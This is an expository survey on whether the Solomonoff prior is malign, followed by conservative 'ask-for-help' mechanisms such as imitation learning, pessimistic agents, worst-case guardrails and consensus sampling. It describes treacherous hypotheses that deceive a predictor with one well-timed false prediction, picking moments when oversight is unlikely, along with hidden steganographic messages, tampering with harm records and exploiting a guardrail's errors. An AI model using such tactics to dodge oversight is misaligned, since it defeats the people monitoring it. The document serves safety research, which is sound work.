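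The Solomonoff prior weights a program by its length, regardless of how long it takes to run. A program that repeats a step $10^{100}$ times can be shorter than one that repeats it 48,219,377 times, because the first number is easier to write down. For the same reason, a program that computes the entire universe from its beginning may be shorter than one that describes the present state of the Earth. Nobody can calculate the prior exactly, since no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print another bit.

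### From simple programs to manipulators

Suppose somebody uses this prior to predict the signal from a camera and will base an important decision on the prediction. The honest hypothesis is a program that computes our universe and prints what the camera records. Christiano's argument, which Xu (2020) expanded in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, says that a rival program could do as well on the data:

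1. *Simple programs can compute whole worlds.* The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, takes only a few bytes in some languages and produces very complex patterns.
2. *Agents evolve in some of these worlds.* Given enough time, they gain control of much of their world.
3. *Some of these agents want to influence other worlds.* If they discover that their own physics is simple, they can infer that a program computing their world has noticeable weight in the Solomonoff prior.
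4. *They can find out where somebody uses the prior, and on what data.* They then make the part of their world that serves as the program's output display the same data, followed by a continuation of their choice.
5. *The program that computes their world and reads out this message needs no more bits than the honest hypothesis.*

If all of this is true, both programs match the data perfectly, and the shorter one largely determines the next prediction. Xu's example of a decision worth influencing is which program to write and run next. If the agents controlled that decision, they could get themselves written into our world.

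Xu's example puts people in the agents' position. A program computes our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could make this program print any message by moving iron around. The program is too long to have much weight, so anyone who wanted to influence the prior would look for places that take fewer bits to specify. In the Game of Life, these might be the cells that were switched on at the start.

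A program that predicts correctly a million times and then lies need not be longer than one that never lies, because the lie doesn't have to be written into the program. The program's text contains only some laws of physics, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. The plan to deceive develops inside the simulated world, as plans do in ours. The rules of the Game of Life, for example, don't mention deception, but a world that runs on them could contain deceivers.

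Xu compares this detour through another world to a trick in an awkward version of the programming language Python. In this version, programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to type out a single command that runs whatever is in quotation marks as ordinary Python. Any safety feature found only in the awkward version would be useless, because the shortest programs would all bypass it.

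### Counting the bits

The argument now depends on which program is shorter. Xu estimates that the rules of the Game of Life contain as little as 4 bytes of information in a suitable language. A starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life might fit into a square of eight by eight cells, which adds 8 bytes, and a rule for reading the output might take another 2. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes and gives 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. Xu guesses that the data identifying an important decision by a user of the prior contain at least a million bytes.

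These figures show that the manipulators' world takes few bits to specify compared with the data, but not that it takes fewer than the honest hypothesis. The laws of our own universe may also be short, but the honest program needs many bits to find the camera, which means picking out one device on one planet and translating its physical state into bits. The manipulators have to find the same data, but they have an advantage because they care only about data that somebody is using for an important decision. They can ignore the insides of stars, clouds of dust and nearly everything else the honest program has to rule out.

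The manipulators can also ignore users whose programming language makes the manipulators' world long to describe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on important decisions in those universes saves the manipulators 30 to 40 bits, which multiplies their weight by a factor between a billion and a trillion. Participants in the debate call this saving the *anthropic update*.

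The following ledger uses invented numbers to show how the comparison works.

| | Honest hypothesis | Manipulators' world |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting state | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Where and how to read the output | 300 bits | 150 bits |
| A world whose agents try this (1 in 1,000) | – | 10 bits |
| Which of a billion important decisions to target | – | 30 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 690 bits |

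Here the manipulators have a 110-bit advantage and practically all the weight. If reading the output took 300 bits in their world too, they would have a 40-bit disadvantage and about a trillionth of the weight. Nobody knows how to measure how many bits it takes in their world, so defenders and critics of the argument can look at the same tally and reach opposite conclusions.

In a version by Wei Dai, which Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the two worlds have the same laws of physics. The manipulators colonise their universe and build a trillion physical reconstructions of the user's planet, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere at a crucial moment. The laws of physics now take the same number of bits to specify for both worlds, and the reconstructions need no extra bits because they develop from the starting state. The comparison then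 depends on whether it takes more bits to point to the real planet or to a reconstruction. The number of reconstructions adds little weight, because picking out one of a trillion similar copies takes about 40 extra bits, so all of them together weigh about as much as a single copy in an equally conspicuous place.

Wyeth also argues that the manipulators' lead is limited. Their physics produces intelligent life that spreads everywhere, so an honest program could use that physics as a definition of intelligence and then search our universe for an intelligent observer. The lead is therefore at most about the number of bits needed to specify the manipulators' physics. By Xu's estimate, that could be around 128 bits, which would still give the manipulators nearly all the weight.

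### One well-timed error

Solomonoff's mixture comes with a strong guarantee. The mixture's probability for any data includes the weight of the honest hypothesis, so if that hypothesis is $K$ bits long and always right,

$$M(x)\ge 2^{-K}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad -\log_2 M(x)\le K.$$

The left side of the last inequality is the mixture's total logarithmic loss in bits. It never exceeds $K$, however many predictions the mixture makes, so the average loss per prediction goes to zero. In the terms of the earlier sections, regret is bounded by a constant.

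The bound limits the sum of the errors but does not restrict when they occur. Suppose a malign hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, and both have been right a million times. At the decisive moment the malign hypothesis predicts falsely, and the mixture gives the truth a probability of about one in a million. The mixture's loss on that prediction is 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits when averaged over all predictions so far. The malign hypothesis then drops out and the mixture predicts perfectly from then on, so its total error stays within the bound even though the user has made the wrong decision.

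The mixture can suffer at most those 20 bits of further excess loss, because the honest hypothesis holds about $2^{-20}$ of the weight. Manipulators could also spread this loss over about twenty occasions, each time with half of the mixture's weight on a false prediction. The influence limiter for recommender systems has the same gap, since it limits the total damage but not when it occurs. Rules that trigger a request for help when the mixture's main hypotheses disagree are meant to catch the decisive moment instead.

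A comment under Wyeth's post adds that a malign hypothesis can make some false predictions without losing any weight in the mixture. If the user asks what would happen under several possible actions, the hypothesis can be wrong about the actions it steers the user away from, because the user never observes their outcomes. Similarly, nobody tested the false 20% forecast in Othman and Sandholm's example.

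### A version without programs

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument with an example that doesn't involve program lengths. Humans have built a superintelligent predictor, the Oracle, which always gives its best estimate of what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome ten years from now if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

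By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a moment like this would take few resources and could benefit a civilisation greatly. There might be millions of simulated decisions of this kind for every real one, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It expects the aliens' values to be more common in the universe than human ones, so it expects most simulators to favour the aliens and to show it an approving president only if humanity gives in. It therefore predicts that giving in will please the president.

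The Oracle has been honest throughout. Matolcsi attributes the disaster to two causes. First, the Oracle and the humans may have different grounds for thinking they are in a simulation. A poor farmer on the border can object that nobody who wanted to deceive an Oracle would bother to simulate a farmer's life in detail. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument for the farmer to make if the farmer existed.

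The larger problem is that the humans asked for a probability when they needed to know what to do. A decision about a whole civilisation's future matters much more in the real world than in a short simulation. Suppose the chance of being in the real world is one in a thousand, but a decision there affects a million times as much. The real world then counts about a thousand times as much as all the simulations together, so the humans should fight.

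Matolcsi gives ordinary reasoners the same advice. While writing about simulations, Matolcsi thought it likely that this was happening inside one, because simulators might be especially interested in people who think about them. A message of thanks might soon appear in the sky. But Matolcsi wouldn't bet $100 on it, since money is worthless to someone whose simulation is about to end. People who want to do good should therefore act almost exactly as if they were in the real world. Matolcsi admits having no good answer for people who care only about themselves.

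*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* is less hopeful about weighting predictions by importance. The manipulators could build real planets that resemble ours, called "zoos", and give the inhabitants control of some region of space. If the user's measure of importance wrongly treats that region as valuable, the zoos get too much weight. So the user would have to know what is important in the universe before they could predict anything.

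Matolcsi's version of the argument is closely related to Christiano's. In Matolcsi's, the manipulators gain influence by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's one simulation is enough if it takes few bits to describe. Matolcsi's version is easier to follow, but it needs a predictor that reasons about its own situation. In Christiano's, the mixture only adds up weights, and all the scheming happens inside the programs.

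### Reaching the output

Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. One objection is that the simplest rules for reading a program's output, such as printing the state of one cell from the beginning of time, produce most of their output before any agents exist. By the time agents evolve, these programs have already printed the wrong data and been ruled out. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the honest hypothesis has the same difficulty, since a program that reads a camera must also specify when to start. Some very large numbers take few bits to write, so specifying a late start need not add many bits. If the output rule reads a cell faster than the agents can calculate each bit, they can do the calculations first and broadcast the results later.

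A more serious difficulty is that the agents inside a computed world can't observe which part of it the program prints. Printing leaves no trace in their world, so they can't test a guess. They might also be unable to tell whether a given state counts as a 0 or a 1. It seems, then, that they can do no better than chance.

The agents can, however, write the same message in many places and in several codes, so they don't need to know which rule is in use. Their message only has to satisfy a larger share of the possible rules than the camera does, and the people who built the camera didn't try to satisfy any. For example, if a rule prints data from the most energetic events in the universe, a civilisation could produce such events on purpose. This answers the objection that the agents know too little, but it requires more resources from them, and it doesn't establish that the camera is harder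 to read than their message.

The manipulators' advantage also depends on how many times the prior is used. If a universe contains a trillion equally important uses, the manipulators need about 40 bits to specify which one they are targeting, and the honest hypothesis may need no more. If the prior is used only once, the manipulators need no bits to specify their target, but the honest hypothesis still needs bits to locate one device in the whole universe. The first person to use such a predictor for a very important decision would therefore be in the most danger.

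### Reasons not to try

The agents might prefer to use their computing power for something they value in their own world. To learn who uses the prior and on what data, they would have to simulate other worlds in great detail. Xu replies that they need to do this only once and can then influence many worlds, and that some worlds have far more computing power than others. But if the user's data depend on exact historical details, even a civilisation with a lot of computing power might not find it worthwhile to reproduce them.

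Different manipulators will also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out, but only if many worlds have similar weights. Since weight halves with every extra bit, a single simple world might dominate for any given programming language. If a hundred worlds did have equal weight, Xu suggests that each could act with a probability of 1%. Each would lose about 7 bits by doing so, and one of them would usually have little competition. Even if the manipulators' efforts did cancel out, the user would get a prediction that depended more on their competition than on the camera.

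nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a different doubt in the comments. If the agents use something like the Solomonoff prior to work out what kind of world they live in, they are potential victims too. Agents who all reason alike could see that everybody is better off if nobody manipulates, and then leave the prior alone. Another commenter replied that the victims would be naive users, who trust the prior without considering that somebody may have tampered with it. If such users are rare, manipulation may not be worth the trouble, but large parts of reality might be full of them. The two ended up largely in agreement that a world without manipulation is possible, though they differed on whether it would be because people trust one another or because nobody uses an unprotected prior.

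### Predicting the unpredictable

nostalgebraist's main objection is that the agents live inside a computable world, and the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. They can't calculate it, and they can't simulate anybody who does. At most, they can simulate people who use a computable approximation. But people choose an approximation because it is practical, and a practical predictor gives little weight to programs that take ages to compute irrelevant galaxies. The agents' own program is of exactly this kind. They can influence the true prior without being able to predict its use, and they can predict the use of practical approximations without being able to influence them.

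Self-reference creates a further problem. If the user's predictor does run the manipulators' program, a faithful simulation of the user contains a simulation of the manipulators, which contains another simulation of the user, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the manipulators see which of their actions the predictor will read, they have already taken it.

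According to the replies, the agents don't need a faithful simulation. An expert on a panel of ten who wants to influence a government can guess which signs of competence it looks for and where the other nine experts are weak, without building a copy of the government. Chess programs also model opponents who model them, and some play well even though they treat the deeper levels very crudely.

nostalgebraist answers that small inaccuracies do not always have small effects. Engineers who ignore the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing get the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. If every level of the simulation approximates the one above it, the errors may grow until nothing useful remains, and nobody has worked out whether they do.

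A mathematical device called a *reflective oracle* can make such self-reference consistent by allowing random answers. It works like the fixed points of performative prediction. If the agents always do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is 50%, and their message turns into noise. But agents who want to send a message don't have to do this. One comment gives an example with $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two fixed points, where the user learns 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify the action, so most of a message would get through.

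This exchange leaves the argument weaker than its premises suggest. Agents could plausibly learn something general about who uses such a prior and why. But a single wrong bit removes their program from the mixture, so they would also have to reproduce a million bytes of somebody's data without an error, which is less plausible.

### A sceptic's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the whole argument on the grounds that Solomonoff's mixture weighs evidence properly. On that view, if the mixture gives significant weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, we should too, and the weight is not the result of an attack.

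Conversations at a conference changed Wyeth's mind. The mixture includes no assumption that anything inside the world is computing it. People who build a predictor know that its data come from a sensor attached to a computer that somebody will consult. In the mixture, this is only one of countless possibilities, and specifying it takes extra bits. The manipulators' hypothesis needs almost no extra bits for the same information, because manipulators attend only to decision makers. The mixture may therefore give simulations more weight than its users should.

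Wyeth compares the result to an argument for the existence of God, which holds that finding oneself a thinking being and not a rock would be surprising unless a thinking being had made the world for beings like itself. This might persuade someone who expected to be a rock, and Solomonoff's mixture is in a similar position.

Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument but still thinks the prior is probably not malign in practice. For the argument to work, the manipulators' world has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with manipulators in other worlds whom they can't easily predict. The user's world must be computable, and its inhabitants must be able to work out what the manipulators want.

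The manipulators' weight should also shrink over time. A hypothesis that predicts interference at a special moment has to specify the moment. There are fewer than $2^n$ descriptions shorter than $n$ bits, so moments with short descriptions become rare. After enough of them have passed without incident, the mixture should assign little probability to future interference. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years. Wei Dai adds that the manipulators could keep starting new simulations that match everything observed so far, so some would always have the interference still to come.

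Most of this debate has taken place in blog posts, and it seems to have paused. The index *Malign Prior Arguments* on the forum LessWrong, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts, of which Wyeth's is the most recent.

### Approximations and time limits

Any predictor that people can build has to be computable, and so lacks some of the Solomonoff prior's virtues. For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence on which it never does better than a coin toss. We calculate its forecast for the next bit, choose the bit to which it gives the lower probability, and repeat. Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963. The construction doesn't work against the true Solomonoff prior, because nobody can compute its forecasts.

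The choice of programming language also becomes more important. Two Solomonoff priors based on different languages almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, but two computable approximations may disagree forever, even if they started from the same language. This makes manipulation harder, since manipulators have to guess the method of approximation as well as the language. It also leaves the user at risk, because an approximation that happens to favour manipulators may never correct itself.

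A common proposal is to keep only programs up to a certain length that finish each prediction within a time limit. Commenters under Wyeth's post point out that such a mixture keeps a version of the error bound, but only relative to predictors that meet the same limits. The time limit excludes programs that compute a whole world full of manipulators, but it also excludes the honest program that computes our universe. The remaining programs are shortcuts that predict the data without simulating everything behind them, and the bound gives no more information than before about when they will make their errors.

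A gentler method penalises run time instead of limiting it. Suppose a program's weight halves each time its run time doubles. A program that runs for $10^{50}$ steps then receives a large penalty, about 166 bits, but so does an honest program that simulates the universe for as long. The penalty helps only if some honest shortcut is much faster than any malign one.

*Some problems with making induction benign* doubts that it would be. A program that can reason about the manipulators in the abstract, as Matolcsi's Oracle does, needn't simulate them, and such reasoning may be both short and fast. A commenter on the post asks how a program could know what the manipulators would write without simulating them. If it can't, it can't make their false prediction either. A malign program inside the outer predictor also couldn't gain weight by predicting more efficiently if the outer predictor already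 used its computing power as well as possible, though real predictors rarely do.

Neural networks are approximations too, but researchers dispute how closely training them resembles a search for short programs. Nora Belrose, who studies which functions are simple for neural networks, would be "shocked" if that simplicity had anything to do with the length of the shortest program. *Some problems with making induction benign* attributes to Christiano the view that networks are probably benign if they never reuse a parameter, because training then has to set the parameters for each step of a computation separately, and a long chain of reasoning about manipulators requires setting many of them. Networks that reuse parameters lack this protection, and a large enough one could run the Game of Life. Matolcsi expects the problem to have little practical importance in the near future, because truthful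 predictors are hard to build and dangerous to obey for more ordinary reasons.

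## Mixtures that ask for help when their hypotheses disagree

When a malign hypothesis finally predicts falsely, an honest hypothesis in the same mixture predicts something else. Averaging their predictions hides this disagreement, and the result mostly follows whichever hypothesis has more weight. Several researchers have proposed rules that treat the disagreement as a warning. Under these rules, a system keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and acts only where the hypotheses agree. Where they disagree, it abstains, asks a trusted person or assumes the worst.

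### Copying someone who can step in

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the idea to a program that learns to act like a particular person, the demonstrator. Earlier theory assumed that such a program could start afresh after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for work without restarts, such as emailing a company's potential clients. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every action the demonstrator might take next, and each step goes as follows:

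1. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number chosen in advance.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. The program takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, $\theta$, the program asks the demonstrator to choose.
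4. If the demonstrator chose, update the weights by Bayes' rule. The program's own actions leave them unchanged.

Suppose a program approves or refuses payments in place of a company's treasurer, with $\alpha = 0.05$. A malign hypothesis makes the same predictions as the honest one about every routine payment, but predicts that the treasurer will approve a transfer of the company's entire reserves to an unknown account. A third, crude hypothesis gives every payment a 50% chance of approval.

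| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Chance of approving a routine payment | Weight after two approvals | Chance of approving the transfer | Weight after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 90% | 32% | 1% | 93% |
| Malign | 60% | 90% | 64% | 99% | 2% |
| Crude | 10% | 50% | 3% | 50% | 5% |

For the first routine payment, the lowest probabilities among the hypotheses are 50% for approving and 10% for refusing, so the program asks the treasurer with the remaining 40% probability. After the treasurer has approved two payments, the crude hypothesis drops out of the set. The other two agree about routine payments, so the program handles them without asking. The malign hypothesis still has twice the weight of the honest one.

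Then the request for the reserves arrives. A Bayesian average would approve it with 66% probability. Cohen and colleagues' rule approves it with 1% probability, refuses it with 1% and asks the treasurer with 98%. If the treasurer refuses, the malign hypothesis drops out of the mixture.

This protection lasts only while the true hypothesis stays in the set. Let $w$ be its prior weight. The reciprocal of its current weight never rises in expectation from one step to the next, and by a standard inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever grows $k$-fold is at most $1/k$. The true hypothesis can drop out only if its weight falls from $w$ to below $\alpha$, so the chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$. In the example this bound is 1 in 6, so a real system would need a much smaller $\alpha$.

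As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the program is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Requests for help add at most $\theta$ times the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. The total chance of any action is therefore at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be without the program. For example, the chance of losing the reserves is 1% + 98% × 1% = 1.98%, compared with 1% if the treasurer made every decision.

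These factors multiply over many steps, so fewer requests also mean a tighter limit on how much likelier a bad event can become. If the values of $\theta$ in a run never add up to more than 5, no event becomes more than $e^5$ (about 150) times as likely. This assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

### What the bounds are worth

Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubed request probabilities is finite. If $A$ is the number of possible actions,

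$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^{\,3}\;\le\; s, \qquad s = \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Requests must therefore become rare, but they need not stop. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the program would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps and would continue making them indefinitely.

A second theorem covers bad events. Suppose an event would have probability $p$ over $t$ steps if the demonstrator did everything. The probability that it happens under the program while the true hypothesis stays in the set is at most

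$$\frac{t^2 s}{\bigl(\ln y - 3\ln\ln(1+y^{1/3})\bigr)^3}, \qquad y=\frac{t^2 s}{27\,p}.$$

The bound goes to zero as $p$ does, so the program will not cause anything that the demonstrator would certainly never cause. But it goes to zero extremely slowly. With two actions, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, $s$ is about $5\times10^{11}$. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is then above 1, and so rules nothing out, unless $p$ is below about $10^{-345{,}000}$. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance about events that are merely very unlikely. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible.

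The rule did far better in simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Clients quit when the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The program started with 531,441 hypotheses about the agent. In one decision, the plausible hypotheses gave one combination of features probabilities between 11% and 44%, so the program used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$ for this setup. The simulation contained no malign hypotheses, so it does not show how many requests for help those would cause.

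### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can outperform its mentor, which a program that only copies the mentor cannot do. The agent's hypotheses are models of the world that predict what reward will follow each action. The agent adds models to a set, from most to least likely, until they hold a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight, such as 95%. A plan's worst case is its lowest expected reward under any model in the set, and the agent chooses the plan whose worst case is highest. If every plan has a worst case of zero, the agent asks the mentor to act. It also asks, with some randomness, when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's worst case.

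Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event. For example, if a reactor has never melted down, the true model of the world has a twin that makes identical predictions until a meltdown and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence before a meltdown can separate the two, so the twin's weight remains a constant fraction $c$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the twin, any plan that causes a meltdown has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The designer never has to describe a meltdown, but the agent's models must be complex enough to recognise one.

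The chance that this protection ever fails is at most $(1-\beta)/(cw)$. If $c$ and $w$ are both one in a thousand, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 99.999999%. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent would also leave it to its mentor to bring about unprecedented benefits. In the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and its chance of asking for help goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long this takes. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

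In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use worst-case estimates of harm to veto actions that another AI proposes. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the correct member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's.

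They keep only plausible theories, using the same $\alpha$ rule as the imitation program. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is never below the true chance of harm for any action. Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 8% and 2%, and their estimates of the chance of harm from some action are 0.1%, 1% and 40%. The weighted average is just under 1%, which a guardrail might accept. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the third theory is kept, so the worst-case estimate is 40%.

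Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails on an agent that chooses among ten slot machines, where an unusually high reward makes the machine explode and ends the game. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average estimate, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. None of the theories in this test was malign, so the test did not include the kind of hidden danger that an average could miss. Small risks also add up over a game, and an agent that always took actions with a 10% chance of an explosion would have a 93% chance of dying within the game's 25 steps.

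A worst-case estimate may also deter tampering with the instrument that records harm. One theory might predict harm, and another might predict *recorded* harm. The two fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, and a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both in the set. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the second theory.

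### Sampling only where models overlap

Asking for help requires somebody to ask. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, abstain instead. They combine $k$ generative models, of which at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which. An unsafe model might hide a secret message in an image so well that no inspection could find it. Their method relies on the probabilities that the models give to each output:

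1. Pick a model at random and let it produce an output.
2. Compute the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give this output, and divide it by the average of all $k$ probabilities. Accept the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
3. If it fails, try again. After $R$ failures, return nothing.

With $s = 1$, the numerator is the lowest probability, as in the imitation program. In each round, the chance of returning a given output equals the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This cannot exceed the average probability among the safest $s$ models. Over $R$ rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of those $s$ models.

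More rounds mean fewer refusals but more risk. Suppose two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%. The method then returns nothing at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and at most 12% with twenty, but the upper limit on the risk doubles. The overlap may be tiny when language models write long texts, because even safe models rarely give the same long text similar probabilities, so the method is better suited to short or tightly specified answers.

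Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, while choosing a source at random would have done so a third of the time. It returned no image for 37% of the prompts when limited to one round, but always returned one when allowed four. However, the bad source was easy to catch because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0.

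A variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) stores the rejected outputs. After the last round, it has a one-half chance of returning one of those that came closest to acceptance, and otherwise returns nothing. This halves the refusals, but it means sometimes returning an output that the original method would have rejected.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, let hypotheses gain influence by keeping promises. Their agent makes a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. For every decision, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent then holds an auction:

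1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Suppose one hypothesis always promises 0.5 and delivers it, while another promises 0.9 and delivers 0.2. If the second starts with a wealth of 2 and we ignore allowances, its wealth falls to 1.3, then 0.6, then 0.2. From the fourth round on, the reliable hypothesis wins.

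A hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent expects will eventually collect enough in allowances to win again, so the agent never dismisses it for good because of a few failures. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent's expectations do not exceed its actual rewards on average.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, a false forecast that an action was bad went uncorrected because nobody tried the action. The auction partly solves this problem. A hypothesis that recommends the action and promises slightly less than the action's true average reward can outbid the others, and the agent then learns that the action is good.

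However, the agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends, which is a bad way to learn about irreversible mistakes. A malign hypothesis could also build up wealth by keeping its promises and then win one decisive auction. It would lose at most 1, however much harm followed, because rewards cannot go below 0.

Testing can also be very slow. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the hypothesis in position $i$ on the list receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. If the current winner bids 0.5, the fifth hypothesis has accumulated enough to outbid it only after about 150,000 rounds, and the tenth only after about $3\times10^{21}$. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit.

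### How many requests malign hypotheses can cause

Some dependence on help is unavoidable when mistakes are irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a program whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so its overall chance is the product of the payoffs. A program with a 99.99% chance in each of 10,000 rounds gets through all of them only 37% of the time. They prove that, in general, a program must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the behaviour of the mentor it asks comes from a class that a program could learn when mistakes are harmless, both the rate of requests and the added risk can go to zero as the run gets longer. The follow-up *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) stresses that the total added risk, not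 just the average per round, has to shrink as the planned run gets longer.

Cohen presented the imitation program in the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). In the comments, Paul Christiano described a hard case with $N$ hypotheses, one of them true, and $N$ dangerous decisions. For every decision, $N-1$ hypotheses agree and one dissents. The dissenter is right only once, when all the false hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. Nothing identifies that decision in advance, so the program has to ask for help every time. A thousand hypotheses of equal weight can therefore require a thousand requests, whereas an ordinary Bayesian mixture would have a total loss of at most about 10 bits. Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a human might be below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

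Cohen agreed that the number of requests could grow this fast and noted that the proven bound is even worse. But Cohen expected most false hypotheses to fail early on ordinary observations. After that, what matters is the total weight of the treacherous hypotheses relative to the true one. Cohen also expected many of them to predict falsely at the same few important moments, so that one request would expose them all. Christiano replied that a request would then be almost certain at those moments, so a competent treacherous hypothesis would do better to predict falsely when a request is less likely.

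Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about the relative weights of the honest and treacherous programs. Cohen guessed that the honest program is shorter than any treacherous one, while Christiano would not be surprised if it were 100 bits longer, which would make its weight smaller by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that asks for help less often, for yes-or-no predictions and deterministic hypotheses. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and the malign ones together have at most $\varepsilon$. The program first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below $\delta$. It then answers without help if all the remaining hypotheses agree, or if those for one answer outweigh those for the other by more than $\varepsilon$, a lead that malign hypotheses alone can't produce.

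At first, each request eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Later, each eliminates at least one hypothesis, and only about $\varepsilon/\delta$ can be left, so the total number of requests is roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $\delta$ is one in a million, that is about 10,000 requests. Christiano accepted that this settles the simple case, but thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the rule useless. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since argued against Christiano's original case for malign hypotheses as it applies to programs that imitate humans.

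### When the truth is missing or help is late

If the true hypothesis is not in the set, all the plausible ones can make the same mistake, and the program won't ask for help. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a main weakness of their results, since no computer model will match a real person exactly. They think a close approximation might be enough, but have not proved it. They also have no general advice on choosing $\alpha$, which requires estimating the true hypothesis's prior weight. Letting the demonstrator make all the early decisions can raise that weight considerably before the program takes over.

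In the formal model, help arrives at once. But when a car is about to crash, the driver has no time to answer a question, and the program has no safe way to wait. Christiano also worried that many systems with such a rule might all stop at the same moment. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of a world full of machines that need supervision.

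Computation is the other obstacle. Cohen and Hutter say their pessimistic agent is practical only with very simple models, and hope that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning will help. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the theories' weights and find the worst plausible theory, but warn that the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in the network's estimates.

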